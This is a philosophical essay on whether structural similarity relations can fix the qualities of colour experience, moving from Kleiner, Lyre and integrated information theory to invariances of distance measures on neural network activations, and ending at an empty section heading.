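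Chalmers thinks that human scientists can study the structure of another species' senses without knowing what its experience is like, just as Mary could learn much of the science of colour in her black-and-white room. This seems right about similarities. A researcher could work out the distances between an animal's colour states from its discriminations, then choose coordinates that fit them. But the old and new coordinates would fit equally well. With people, we can choose between them because people tell us that orange looks like a mixture and that some yellows don't. Chalmers doesn't propose a substitute for this evidence in animals, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't assume which behaviour goes with an experience of purity.

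### Likeness that survives a change

Kleiner also looks for something in experience that corresponds to the relation, but he states a condition for it, taken from Kleiner and Ludwig's *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023). They were dissatisfied with accepting a structure as soon as its points stand for qualities and its axioms hold, because one can always redefine a structure so that it still meets both criteria.

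For example, let d be the distance on the ring of hues, and let f assign a positive number to each hue. Then (f(a) + f(b)) × d(a, b) is another function on pairs of hues. It is symmetric and is zero only between a hue and itself. It need not be a metric, but we can choose axioms to suit it. If f is 10 for red and 1 for the other three hues, the function gives (10 + 1) × 1 = 11 for the neighbours red and yellow, but (1 + 1) × 2 = 4 for the opposites yellow and blue. By this function, yellow is more like blue than like red. We cannot tell from the usual practice which of the two functions belongs to experience.

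Kleiner's remedy is to strengthen, in three steps, the requirement that the relation exist. He starts from higher-order phenomenal properties, which an experience has relative to other phenomenal properties in it. An example is seeing two shades of red as similar. The simplest requirement would be that there is a higher-order phenomenal property for every relation in the structure. Newman's theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it provides lists of pairs and not experiences. But the requirement is far too weak, because the property needn't have anything to do with the relation. For example, hearing one note as louder than another would satisfy the requirement for a relation on a ring of hues.

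Next, we can require that the property and the relation have the same arity, or number of places. Likeness between two hues has two places, and so does a relation that consists of pairs. This requirement excludes "lies between", which has three places, but it doesn't exclude loudness. All the rings we can form on four hues consist of pairs, so if one of them meets the requirement, they all do.

In the last step, Kleiner considers variations, which are changes from one experience to another that replace some phenomenal properties with others, as when someone who was seeing red comes to see blue. Kleiner and Ludwig allow variations that an experimenter induces, that occur naturally or that we only imagine. A variation may or may not preserve a mathematical relation or an experienced likeness. Kleiner calls a phenomenal property an R-property when it persists through exactly those variations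 that preserve the relation R. A structure belongs to experience only if each of its relations has such a property.

We can apply this to the woman's two rings. Suppose she sees two cards side by side, and we replace them with two others. The table shows what happens to the pair in each ring.

| Change in what she sees | Ring from the firing cells | Ring from the rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| red beside yellow, then yellow beside green | the pair stays close | the pair goes from close to opposite |
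| red beside yellow, then red beside green | the pair goes from close to opposite | the pair stays close |

Suppose she sees a likeness between the first two hues that persists through the first change and disappears in the second. This likeness can't be an R-property for the ring from the rhythm, since it disappears when that ring is preserved. It can be an R-property for the ring from the firing cells, provided it also meets Kleiner's condition under all the other changes. The condition therefore explains how her experience could single out one of two relations that are equally natural and equally effective in her brain.

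The condition works only if there are few higher-order phenomenal properties. If being a pair on the rhythm's list were itself a phenomenal property, it would persist through exactly the right changes, and the rhythm would meet the condition as well. Kleiner has to say that she experiences the likeness but not membership of the list. That is plausible, but it isn't a fact about structure. Kleiner's definition uses the notion of a phenomenal property for both the hues and the likeness between them, so his result seems to confirm Chalmers's view that every construction of this kind needs some non-logical notion, although Kleiner claims that it challenges that view.

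For the same reason, the condition is hard to apply without reports. An experimenter can change the cards in front of a pigeon, but she must also find out whether an experienced likeness survived the change. She could train the pigeon to peck when the two halves of a display are alike, then see which new pairs it pecks at. This would show which pairs it treats as alike, but she would need a theory connecting pecking with experience to conclude that it experiences them as alike. Kleiner's condition keeps Newman's theorem from making claims about the pigeon's experience automatically true, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether they are true.

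Kleiner also has a version for the world at large, which replaces experiences with possible worlds that obey the laws of nature, and phenomenal properties with properties of any kind. Researchers could test such claims without reports, by repeating an experiment under different conditions. But this version gives no way to choose between the woman's two rings, because it drops the restriction to what she experiences. "Differing in exactly one cell" is a physical property of two states that is present exactly when the first ring is, and "a quarter of a cycle apart" is present exactly when the second is.

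### Colour spaces without symmetry

Kleiner's definition grew out of the idea that a structure's automorphisms characterise it. He worries about structures whose only automorphism leaves everything in place, because we can add to such a structure without changing its automorphisms. Suppose the four hues, from lightest to darkest, are yellow, green, red and blue. Only the mapping that leaves every hue in place preserves "lighter than" on the whole set. The same is true of the other 23 ways to order four hues, so automorphisms can't distinguish "lighter than" from any of them.

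Kleiner suggests that better mathematics might solve this problem, but he also argues that the problem is harmless, because such relations can't belong to the structure of experience anyway. His argument uses a lemma about relations that hold in at least two cases occurring in different experiences. According to the lemma, if no change preserves such a relation with respect to any of the things it relates, it has no R-property. To prove this, suppose it had one. An R-property has to be present wherever the relation holds, and so in both experiences. A change that takes the first case to the second then preserves the property, and by the definition of an R-property it also preserves the relation. This contradicts the assumption that no change does. Kleiner concludes that a relation whose only automorphism moves nothing isn't a possible subject of a structural claim.

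This conclusion would be a problem for structuralists. They can single out red by its position alone only if colour space lacks symmetry, as real colour spaces may well do. Kleiner allows a space to be asymmetric if several relations produce the asymmetry together and each has automorphisms of its own. But a single relation such as "lighter than" would still be excluded, even though we plainly see some colours as lighter than others.

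An asymmetric colour space does not meet the lemma's condition, because Kleiner's formal definition considers one pair at a time, not the whole space. Suppose the woman first sees yellow beside green and then red beside blue, so that the change takes yellow to red and green to blue. Yellow is lighter than green, and red is lighter than blue, so the change preserves "lighter than" for this pair, even though it is not part of any automorphism of the four hues. Her experience of one colour as lighter than the other also persists, as an R-property should.

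A space in which all six distances between four hues are different also fails to meet the condition. Kleiner treats degrees of similarity as things we experience, so a change can take one pair of hues and its degree to another pair and its degree. By his definition, this change preserves the distance function. In general, if a relation holds in two experiences, a change that takes the first case to the second preserves it. So no relation can satisfy both the lemma's assumption and its condition. The lemma is true, but it excludes nothing, and Kleiner has not shown that asymmetric spaces fall outside his theory.

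Considering one pair at a time also removes his original worry, because each of the 23 rival orders puts some darker hue above some lighter one, and the woman doesn't experience the darker hue as lighter. But the condition then no longer involves automorphisms. It becomes, roughly, that a relation belongs to experience if its pairs are exactly those between which some experienced relation holds. This is very close to Carnap's requirement that the pairs in a founded relation have something in common that can be experienced.

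### Is experience already mathematical?

Kleiner thinks his condition is better than a restriction to natural relations, although the restriction looks simpler. He repeats two familiar complaints, that scientists may change their minds about what is natural and that identifying natural kinds may take non-structural language. His third complaint, which he considers more fundamental, is that saying there is a natural relation in the mathematical sense assumes that the world itself has mathematical structure. Kleiner denies this for experience, since nobody experiences colours as a metric space. For him, mathematics is a useful way to describe experiences.

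Kleiner infers that a defender of naturalness can only mean that some natural property accompanies each mathematical relation. This is his own first step with "natural" in place of "phenomenal", and it fails for the same reason, because the property needn't have anything to do with the relation. To repair it, the defender would have to add that the property persists through exactly the right changes, and would end up with Kleiner's condition.

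The restriction doesn't require any sets of tuples to be built into experience, though the objection is fair against anyone who thinks that some are. "A natural relation arranges these hues in a ring" can mean that a natural relation holds between some pairs of hues and not others, and that the pairs it holds between form a ring. Touching arranges four coins in a square in this sense, which doesn't require the coins to be mathematical. The pattern also depends on the relation, since it consists of the pairs that the relation holds between.

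On this reading, Kleiner's condition and the restriction to natural relations both begin with a relation that holds between the qualities and use the mathematics to record where it holds. For Kleiner, we must experience that relation, while for Lewis it could be one that only a physiologist would discover. The case of the rhythm favours Kleiner if we want to know how things look to the woman, but Lewis's relations are easier to investigate in creatures that can't report their experiences.

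### Space and time

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, looks for the privileged relations at the sense organs, where light, pressure and chemicals all become nerve impulses. This conversion loses whatever distinguishes light from pressure in itself. Lyre argues that it preserves only relations, as differences in the rate or timing of the impulses. This raises what he calls the Newman problem of the brain. If a brain has only an ordering of its own states, nothing seems to determine which ordering in the world these states represent. It could be "greater than", "older than" or "more jealous than".

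Lyre's solution is that some relations in space and time pass into the nervous system intact. If someone taps two places on your arm, one after the other, the taps excite two separate nerve fibres, one before the other. The order of the taps reaches the brain, and so does their separation, at least as a separation between fibres, though the mechanical force does not. Two flashes at different places on the retina work the same way. He takes the idea from Russell, who told Newman he had always assumed that our perceptions are continuous in space and time with the rest of the world.

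Lyre extends this beyond space and time by pointing out that the senses overlap. We can see a black surface in the sun and feel that it is hot, or feel a sugar cube on the tongue while tasting that it is sweet. These overlaps calibrate the senses against one another, so a connection between brain and world that begins with touch and timing can spread to colour and taste.

The non-structural fact behind this proposal is that "earlier than" means the same for taps as for nerve impulses. The proposal is also easy to test without a report, since a researcher can tap two places on any animal's skin and record which fibre fires first. The other proposals are harder to test.

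However, Lyre's solution addresses how neural states can represent the world, but not which relation among sensory states makes one of them red. The hues of the four cards don't differ in place or time. The order in which the woman saw them did form a ring, but it put red next to green and had nothing to do with how they looked. Overlap between the senses can connect the look of a black surface with the feeling of heat, but it doesn't explain why red should be closer to orange than to blue.

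For qualities, Lyre instead holds that the specific content of a perceptual state consists in the structural facts encoded in all the discriminations that the sensory system can perform. This is close to Rosenthal's view, which derives similarity from discrimination. Lyre adds that the structure of experience mirrors a structure in the brain. The mapping from neural states to experiences preserves relations and may take several neural states to one experience. Newman's construction makes this claim trivial too if any list of neural states can serve as the neural relation. Lyre accepts that we must specify the relations at least in part, but his appeal to space and time specifies only those that represent spatial and temporal relations. He also says that his theory covers what a conscious state is like, not which states are conscious.

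### Causal structure within an experience

Integrated information theorists explain the similarities between experiences by the structure of each experience, rather than the other way round. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) contrast their theory with research in which people rate how similar their experiences are. Such research describes red by its relations to other qualities. According to integrated information theory, each experience has a structure that doesn't depend on other experiences. The theorists summarise this as "all quality is structure". On this view, red is more like orange than like blue because its internal structure is more like that of orange.

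The structure consists of the causal effects that the units of a system, such as nerve cells, have on one another, which an observer can establish by manipulating them step by step. The theory identifies the quality of an experience with the shape of this causal structure, and each phenomenal part or relation with a causal counterpart. Hendren and colleagues offer this as a principled answer to Newman's objection, because similarities between qualities then rest on what each quality is in itself.

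The causal part of this answer is sound, because "cause" keeps its meaning. But the theorists have also given up structuralism about qualities. On their account, red would be what it is even if there were no other colours, and the similarities between qualities follow from the qualities themselves.

The phenomenal half is weaker. For the experience of visual space, the theorists can partly describe the parts and relations that introspection reveals, then look for a matching causal structure. They admit that this is impossible for red, which just looks red and doesn't seem to have parts. They hypothesise that closely connected groups of colour-selective cells have causal structures, which they call kernels, that correspond to the colours. For now, the kernel of a colour is only a placeholder. If we can't say what parts redness has or how they are related in experience, then by Newman's theorem,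 redness needs only the right number of parts for some phenomenal structure of it to match the kernel. Newman's objection therefore still applies to qualities like red, which structuralists most want to explain.

Even if we knew the kernels, we would still have to decide how to compare them. Suppose the kernel of red has 6 parts and 9 relations, the kernel of orange has 6 parts and 15 relations, and the kernel of blue has 8 parts and 9 relations. Red is then closer to orange in number of parts but closer to blue in number of relations. Real kernels would be much more complicated, and Hendren and colleagues say that any two might be aligned in more than one way, for instance by brightness instead of hue. An earlier version of the theory had a standard distance between causal structures, but the current version does not automatically provide one.

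They suggest borrowing a method that Kawakita and colleagues used to compare people's judgments of 93 colours. The method finds the best match between two sets of points using only the distances within each set, so it doesn't assume in advance that one person's red corresponds to another's. In its usual form it handles only relations between pairs, but causal structures also contain relations among three or more things. Researchers are still working on extending the method to cover these.

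Hendren and colleagues propose to find the right aspect of the kernels by picking the causal pattern whose alignment reproduces people's similarity judgments. As it stands, this plan is circular in the same way as choosing a relation between brain states because it yields the familiar ring of hues. A researcher could avoid the circularity by using judgments of half the colours to choose the pattern and testing it on the other half, or by using the pattern to predict the judgments of people with unusual colour vision.

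The theorists want to apply their theory where there are no reports, including to unresponsive patients, animals and artificial systems. The calculation doesn't require the system to speak. But working out the causal structure of even a small piece of cortex is very hard, and the choice of pattern and of distance would come from human reports. Applying both to a bat assumes that the pattern that makes colours alike for us also makes echoes alike for the bat.

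### Is there one similarity of colours?

All four proposals would face a problem if there were no single relation of colour similarity. Davies collects reasons to think that similarity depends heavily on context. Lewis observed that we can truly say both that Ted and Fred are very alike and that they are very different, because "alike" covers many relations. Quine noted that a marsupial mouse is more similar to an ordinary mouse than to a kangaroo by everyday standards, but less similar by zoological standards. Psychologists have found that the weight people give to a feature varies with the objects and the task.

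Davies discusses this in defence of the view that colours are ways in which surfaces reflect light. Opponents argue that blue is more similar to purple than to green, that the corresponding ways of reflecting light don't show this pattern of similarity, and that colours therefore can't be ways of reflecting light. One might reply that "similar" changes its meaning halfway through the argument, as "big" does when we call something a big mouse but not a big animal. Davies finds this reply inconclusive, because the opponents can fix the meaning. They can take whatever relation a speaker expresses by "similar" on a particular occasion, and ask whether the ways of reflecting light stand in that relation.

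The same device gives a structuralist one relation for each occasion, but he needs to know which occasion determines what red is. Suppose the coordinates for redness, blueness and brightness are (0.4, 0, 0.8) for a pink, (1, 0, −0.2) for a deep red and (0, 0.4, 0.8) for a pale blue. If we add up the differences, the pink is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 from the red and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from the blue. If we care mostly about hue and give brightness a tenth of its weight, the pink is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 from the red and still 0.8 from the blue. The pink now resembles the red more than it resembles the blue, although none of the three colours looks any different.

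This example suggests that it is better to privilege dimensions than a single relation of overall similarity, because the coordinates stayed the same and only the weights depended on what we cared about. Kleiner's condition can allow for this if likeness in hue and likeness in brightness are separate phenomenal properties, each with its own relation. If there were only one experienced likeness, and it followed the woman's attention, it would come and go without any change in the hues, and no fixed relation would have an R-property.

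How much this matters depends on what the structuralist claims. Chalmers has some sympathy for methodological structuralism, the view that scientists should concentrate on the structure of experience even if there is more to experience than structure. A scientist with that aim can measure several relations and report the results for each. A metaphysical structuralist, who holds that a quality is nothing more than its relations, has to say which relations make red what it is. Negro (2025) rejects the metaphysical view in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*.

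Philosophers also dispute whether colour similarity is a relation between experiences. Some, including Shoemaker and Lewis, have held that blue is more similar to purple than to green because the experience of blue is more similar to the experience of purple than to the experience of green. Alex Byrne objects that we count experiences of teal and turquoise as similar because teal is similar to turquoise, and that we find this out by looking at the colours, not by examining our experiences. If Byrne is right, a structuralist who starts with similarities between experiences is starting with something that derives from similarities between colours.

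Davies agrees with this criticism. He proposes that ways of reflecting light have the same similarity relations as the colours, but that nobody could learn this from optics. Mary could know everything about how surfaces reflect light and still have to see blue, purple and green to learn which two are most alike. His proposal concerns surfaces, but if neuroscience couldn't reveal the similarities between brain states either, one relation could be the right one even though a complete physical description of the brain wouldn't single it out. The woman could still discover it by looking at her cards. If a creature couldn't report its experiences, researchers would have only its behaviour as evidence.

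## Distances between network activations and what leaves them unchanged

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas nobody can read the woman's experience off her brain. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products, often applies a simple function to the sum, and passes on the result. The list of numbers that one layer produces for a given input is its activation. Just as two numbers specify a point on a plane, an activation of 768 numbers, a common length in small language models, specifies a point in a 768-dimensional space with one axis for each unit.

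If we give a network pictures of coloured cards, each card has a point in a layer's activation space, and every two points have a distance. But the same network can be written down with different numbers, and the distances may depend on which numbers we choose. That would be a problem for treating the layer as a ready-made quality space, even though the distances seem to avoid Newman's objection because they follow from a short formula and numbers that the network uses, not from an arbitrary list.

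### Sparse and smooth coding

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to propose indicators for assessing whether an AI system is conscious. One indicator is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. A code is sparse if only a few units respond to each quality. It is smooth if it represents qualities along a continuum instead of sorting stimuli into absolute categories.

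The indicator comes from a higher-order theory that says there is no consciousness without qualities. The theory explains qualities in terms of discrimination, much as Rosenthal does. To experience the red of a tulip, one must know implicitly how it compares with the red of an apple and the green of a leaf. The hypothesis is that a perceptual system stores this knowledge using sparse and smooth coding.

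Butlin and colleagues think AI systems may meet the condition fairly easily, because all deep networks use smooth spaces and engineers know how to make codes sparse. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that Butlin and colleagues assume computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. On that view, a network's qualities can't depend on anything that changes while its computations stay the same.

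### Rescaling one unit

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activation is (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for orange and (0, 2) for blue. Red is at distance 1 from orange and 2 from blue, so orange is nearer, as it should be.

A unit in the next layer receives w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations and w₁ and w₂ are the weights on them. If we multiply the first activation by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4, the next unit receives

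(w₁/4)(4h₁) + w₂h₂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂,

exactly as before. We can do this by multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 4, provided that the unit passes on its sum unchanged or only replaces negative sums with zero. Every later layer then produces the same numbers for every input, and so does the network as a whole. Computers store numbers in binary, where multiplying by 4 is normally exact, so there isn't even a rounding error.

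But orange is now at (4, 0), while red and blue have not moved. Red is now 4 from orange and still 2 from blue, so blue is nearer. Any factor greater than 2 would have reversed the order. The two versions of the network behave identically, so what the network computes does not determine the ordinary distance between its activations.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general principle that if changing a network's internal numbers alters some quantity but preserves the function the network computes, that quantity is a property of one way of writing the network down, not of the function.

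The indicator doesn't say which distance to use, and without one, sparse and smooth coding doesn't determine a quality space. The rescaled network's code is as sparse as the original's, because zeros stay zeros, and as smooth, because multiplying by 4 creates no jumps. Both versions therefore meet the condition equally well, although their nearest neighbours differ. The theory behind the indicator does specify a relation, discriminability, but distance between activations need not match it.

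Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow such changes too. In their attention mechanism, each position in a text has a query and a key, both lists of numbers. The network multiplies a query and a key entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum determines how much one position draws on another. If we multiply the first entry of every key by 4 and divide the first entry of every query by 4, all these sums stay the same. Many transformers also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which limits the changes that keep the sums the same. Yao and colleagues show that we can still rescale different pairs of entries by different factors, which is enough to change distances and angles between keys.

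Some relations between activations stay the same under any invertible linear change, meaning any combination of stretching, rotating and shearing that we can reverse. If orange lies exactly midway between red and yellow on a straight line, it still does after such a change. So "orange is between red and yellow" can be a fact about what the network computes even when "orange is nearer to red than blue is" is not. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. But real activations rarely lie exactly on a line, and we need a distance again to say that orange is close to it.

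### Five measures of closeness

The Euclidean distance between activations x and y is the ordinary straight-line distance,

√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …).

Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin and ignores lengths. It divides x · y, the sum of the products of matching entries, by the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for activations that point the same way and 0 for activations at right angles. In the example, cosine similarity is undefined for red, because (0, 0) has no direction. A grey at (1, 1) has similarity 0.71 to both orange and blue. After the rescaling, the grey is at (4, 1), and its similarity is 0.97 to orange and 0.24 to blue.

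Covariance-scaled distance, also known as Mahalanobis distance, measures differences relative to how much the activations vary over some sample of inputs. If Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, the distance is

√((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)),

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. When the units vary independently, this means measuring along each axis in standard deviations. Multiplying a unit by 4 also multiplies its standard deviation by 4, so the distance stays the same. But it depends on the sample. If both units have standard deviation 1, red is at distance 1 from orange and 2 from blue. If we choose inputs on which the second unit has standard deviation 4, blue is at distance 0.5 and is the nearer of the two.

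The causal inner product of Kiho Park and colleagues addresses a different problem. Researchers look for a concept in a network either by reading it with a probe, which is a list of weights applied to the activation, or by steering the output with a list of numbers added to the activation. Rescaling affects these two lists differently, although people often compare them as if they were the same kind of thing. Suppose both lists are (1, 1). If we multiply the first unit's activation by 4, the steering list has to become (4, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe has to become (¼, 1) to give the same reading. Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.47, although neither the reading nor the steering effect has changed.

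An inner product defines lengths and angles, and Park and colleagues choose one that puts the two lists on the same footing. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how this works at the last layer of a language model. It applies an invertible map A to the vectors that stand for the possible next words and the matching inverse map to the activations. The output probabilities are the same whichever A we choose, so we can't use them to determine which A is right.

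Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement. Concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, should be at right angles. In practice, they use the covariance C of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The distance between two activations is then

√((x − y)ᵀ C (x − y)).

Yao and colleagues report an objection by Golechha and colleagues that most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, and that rescaling by a covariance can produce right angles by itself. Finding right angles is therefore weak evidence that the network has organised its concepts in this way.

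A fifth measure starts from the outputs and works backwards. Let J be the table of rates at which each output changes as each unit changes, and let F be a rule for measuring differences between outputs. The metric pulled back from the outputs is

G = JᵀFJ,

and a small step v in the activation has squared length vᵀGv. In words, a step is as long as the change it makes to the outputs.

Suppose the network has two outputs, 3h₁ and h₂, and we measure differences between outputs by Euclidean distance. Then J is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The step from red to orange has squared length 9 × 1² = 9, and the step from red to blue has squared length 1 × 2² = 4, so the distances are 3 and 2. After the rescaling, the first output is ¾ of the rescaled h₁, so the first entry of G is 9/16. The step to orange now has squared length 9/16 × 4² = 9, and the step to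 blue still has 4, so both distances are unchanged.

This works for every invertible linear map A. If the activations x become Ax and the later weights compensate, J becomes JA⁻¹ and the step v becomes Av. Since JA⁻¹Av = Jv, the step has the same effect on the outputs and the same length.

In this example, blue is nearer to red than orange is under G, in both versions of the network. If the outputs had been h₁ and h₂, orange would have been nearer. So G avoids the objection from rescaling, but it doesn't guarantee the familiar order of the colours.

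The table shows how each measure responds to several changes, assuming the later weights compensate for each change so that every output stays the same. The entries for Park and colleagues' measure apply to the last layer.

| Measure | Rotating the axes | Multiplying all units by one positive number | Multiplying one unit by 4 | Adding a constant to a unit | Adding a unit that no later unit uses |
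|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | same | changes, but not the order of distances | changes | same | changes |
| Cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Covariance-scaled distance | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Causal inner product, with C | same | same | same | same | same |
| Pulled-back metric G | same | same | same | same | same |

The last column matters because a layer can contain activity that has no effect. An extra unit that is 0 for red and blue and 10 for orange moves orange far from red in Euclidean distance, even if all its outgoing weights are zero. With those weights at zero, the unit makes no difference under G or the causal inner product, because both take the outgoing weights into account.

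The last two measures are closely related in language models. A step in the last layer's activation raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. If F is the Fisher information, the usual choice for probabilities, the squared length of the step under G is the variance of these changes in score, with each word weighted by its current probability. The version of the causal inner product that uses C gives the same variance with every word weighted equally. When a model is about to complete "The ripe tomato is", the step's length under G therefore depends mostly on how the step changes the scores of likely words, while the causal inner product gives every rare word the same weight as "red".

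G also resembles Rosenthal's relation, because under Fisher information, the distance between two nearby states depends on how easily an observer could tell them apart from samples of the network's outputs. But G gives only the lengths of small steps. If the later layers are not linear, the distance between red and blue is the length of the shortest path between them, which may be hard to compute. The distance between two different activations can also be zero if they produce the same outputs. And a language model's outputs depend on the surrounding text, so two states may be far apart in a sentence about tomatoes and close together in one about tax. A structuralist who adopts G still has to say which outputs and which contexts determine what red is.

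Yao and colleagues construct a similar measure for keys in attention. Their distance between two keys is the root-mean-square change in attention scores when one key replaces the other, computed over the queries that occur. They propose it as an alternative to the cosine similarity in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting some of a model's stored keys. KeyDiff can delete different keys in two versions of a network that compute the same function, whereas using the new distance leads to the same deletions in both.

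### More units than examples

The covariance-scaled distance does not depend on scale, but it becomes useless with too few examples. If we compute Σ from just red, orange and blue, the variances are 2/9 and 8/9 and the covariance is −2/9. Every pair of colours is then √6 apart. We would get the same distances wherever the colours were, as long as they did not lie on one line.

This is an instance of a general problem with methods for comparing networks, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues identified in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table with a row for each of n examples and a column for each unit, and let Y be another table of the same size. Let s(X, Z) measure how similar X is to another representation Z, and suppose that s stays the same when we apply any invertible linear map to X. They prove that if X and Y both have rank n, then s(X,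 Z) = s(Y, Z). A table has rank n when no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many units as examples.

To prove this, we add p − n rows to X to make a square, invertible table X′, and do the same to Y to make Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is an invertible map, and XA = Y. Since invertible maps don't change s, replacing X with Y gives the same score, even if the two networks represent the examples in completely different ways.

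The same reasoning applies to distances within one network. Suppose we calculate distances between n colours from their activations alone, using a method whose results stay the same under every invertible linear change. Every full-rank table of activations then gives the same distances, including the table we get by swapping the rows for red and blue. So swapping any two colours leaves the distances unchanged, and all the colours must be equally far apart.

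Kawakita and colleagues' study of human judgments used 93 colours, far fewer than the number of units in a 768-unit layer. If the layer's activations for these colours are linearly independent, some linear map takes them exactly to the colours' positions in a human colour space. Another takes them to the positions we get by shuffling the colour names. So we would learn nothing about the network merely by finding a linear map that recovers the human space.

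This is very similar to Newman's theorem, with linear maps in place of lists of pairs. In both cases, we lose all information because we allow too many ways of matching things up.

A linear map differs from the list of pairs in Newman's construction in two important ways. It has a fixed number of adjustable entries, so additional examples make it harder to fit, whereas one can always extend the list to cover additional objects. With several thousand colours and 768 units, usually no linear map will fit a shuffled colour space. A linear map also makes predictions about colours that we did not use to find it, and these can be wrong, while a list of pairs makes no predictions about anything that is not on it.

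The theorem also covers only measures calculated from activations alone, so it doesn't apply to G, which uses the weights as well. If we exchange the activations for red and blue but leave the later layers unchanged, the network responds differently to the two colours, and G can change as a result.

Kornblith and colleagues concluded instead that a good measure should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear map. They proposed centred kernel alignment, which computes the similarities between all pairs of examples in each network and then compares the two sets of similarities. As evidence that the relative scale of different directions matters, they found that the activations of networks trained from different random starting weights vary most along similar directions, so the Euclidean distances between examples are also similar.

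Their tests on transformers showed that scale carries useful information at some points in a network, but that ignoring it is sometimes better. They trained ten translation models that differed only in their starting weights, and used each measure to find which layers of two models corresponded. With activations taken just after a step that rescales each unit, a linear version of their measure was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for an older measure that ignores all invertible linear changes. With activations taken just after the attention and feed-forward steps, the older measure did better, at 94.9 per cent compared with 86.0 per cent.

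*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives another reason not to ignore every linear change. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit, is an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves. This is compatible with the example of the three colours, where the outputs stayed the same only because we also changed the outgoing weights. If nothing compensates for a rescaling, a measure that is unaffected by it misses a difference in behaviour.

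### Privileged axes

So far, we have allowed any invertible linear change, but many parts of a network permit fewer such changes. Interpretability researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis when something about the network makes the layer's axes special.

The most common cause is a function that acts on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). So a later layer can't in general compensate for a rotation before ReLU.

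ReLU still allows us to multiply a unit by 4, so the scale along each axis is arbitrary even though the axes themselves are privileged. That rescaling was enough to reverse the order of red's neighbours, so a privileged basis doesn't by itself give us a privileged distance. Some other functions, such as GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, are more restrictive. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and 4 into 4.00, so multiplying the incoming weights by 4 doesn't multiply the result by 4. The scale is then no longer arbitrary, but Euclidean distance may still be the wrong measure because it counts every unit equally, however little the later layers use it.

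Normalisation restricts the possible changes in a different way. Many transformers divide an activation by a measure of its overall size. If that measure is length, orange stays at (1, 0) and the grey at (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71). If we multiply the first unit by 4 beforehand, orange still ends up at (1, 0), but the grey ends up at (0.97, 0.24). No fixed outgoing weights can restore both, since the first number is already right for orange but too large for the grey. A rotation doesn't affect length, though, and later weights can undo it. So this kind of normalisation rules out rescaling units separately without making any axis special. It also gives some justification for cosine similarity, since two activations that differ only in length have the same effect on whatever follows.

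Optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, can also favour some axes. As Kornblith and colleagues explain, plain gradient descent is unaffected by rotations if the starting weights favour no direction. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's step according to that weight's own recent gradients. If the gradient is steadily 3 for one weight and 0.1 for another, Adam takes steps of about the same size for both, whereas gradient descent takes steps thirty times as large for the first. Adam would therefore follow a different path if the axes were rotated.

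*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) illustrates how such choices affect distances. In transformers, the activation vectors for certain tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, can grow far longer than the rest. In a small three-layer model, these unusually long vectors disappeared when the researchers replaced the Adam optimiser with stochastic gradient descent and changed the function that computes attention. They attribute the growth to the way Adam turns shrinking gradients into steps of constant size. The Euclidean distance between the activations for the start token and the word "red" may therefore depend more on the optimiser than on anything about red.

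There is evidence that individual axes sometimes matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) claims that a small number of individual units do much of the computation behind a given output. One of the units it lists for the target word "big" responds to words such as "largest", "biggest" and "size". If units like this exist for colours, a distance that respects the axes would have some basis in how the network works.

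The evidence is different for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In most layers, the models' working content stayed nearly at right angles to the read-out directions, along which the last layer scores the possible next words. He argues that this protects the emerging prediction while attention mixes information from different words. He also tested rotations of the values that attention mixes. A 10-degree rotation towards the read-out did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size.

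The read-out directions are therefore special, but the axes within the remaining space appear to be arbitrary. Oskin took two models that differed only in their random starting point and aligned them by their read-outs. He found that their internal frames were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be. He also drew a set of axes at random before training and steered the model toward using them. The model adopted them and performed as well as before.

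These results also show why G should run through all the later layers. If we took the read-out directions as the outputs of an early layer, content at right angles to them would have almost zero length, even though later layers depend on it.

### Natural relation or accident of engineering?

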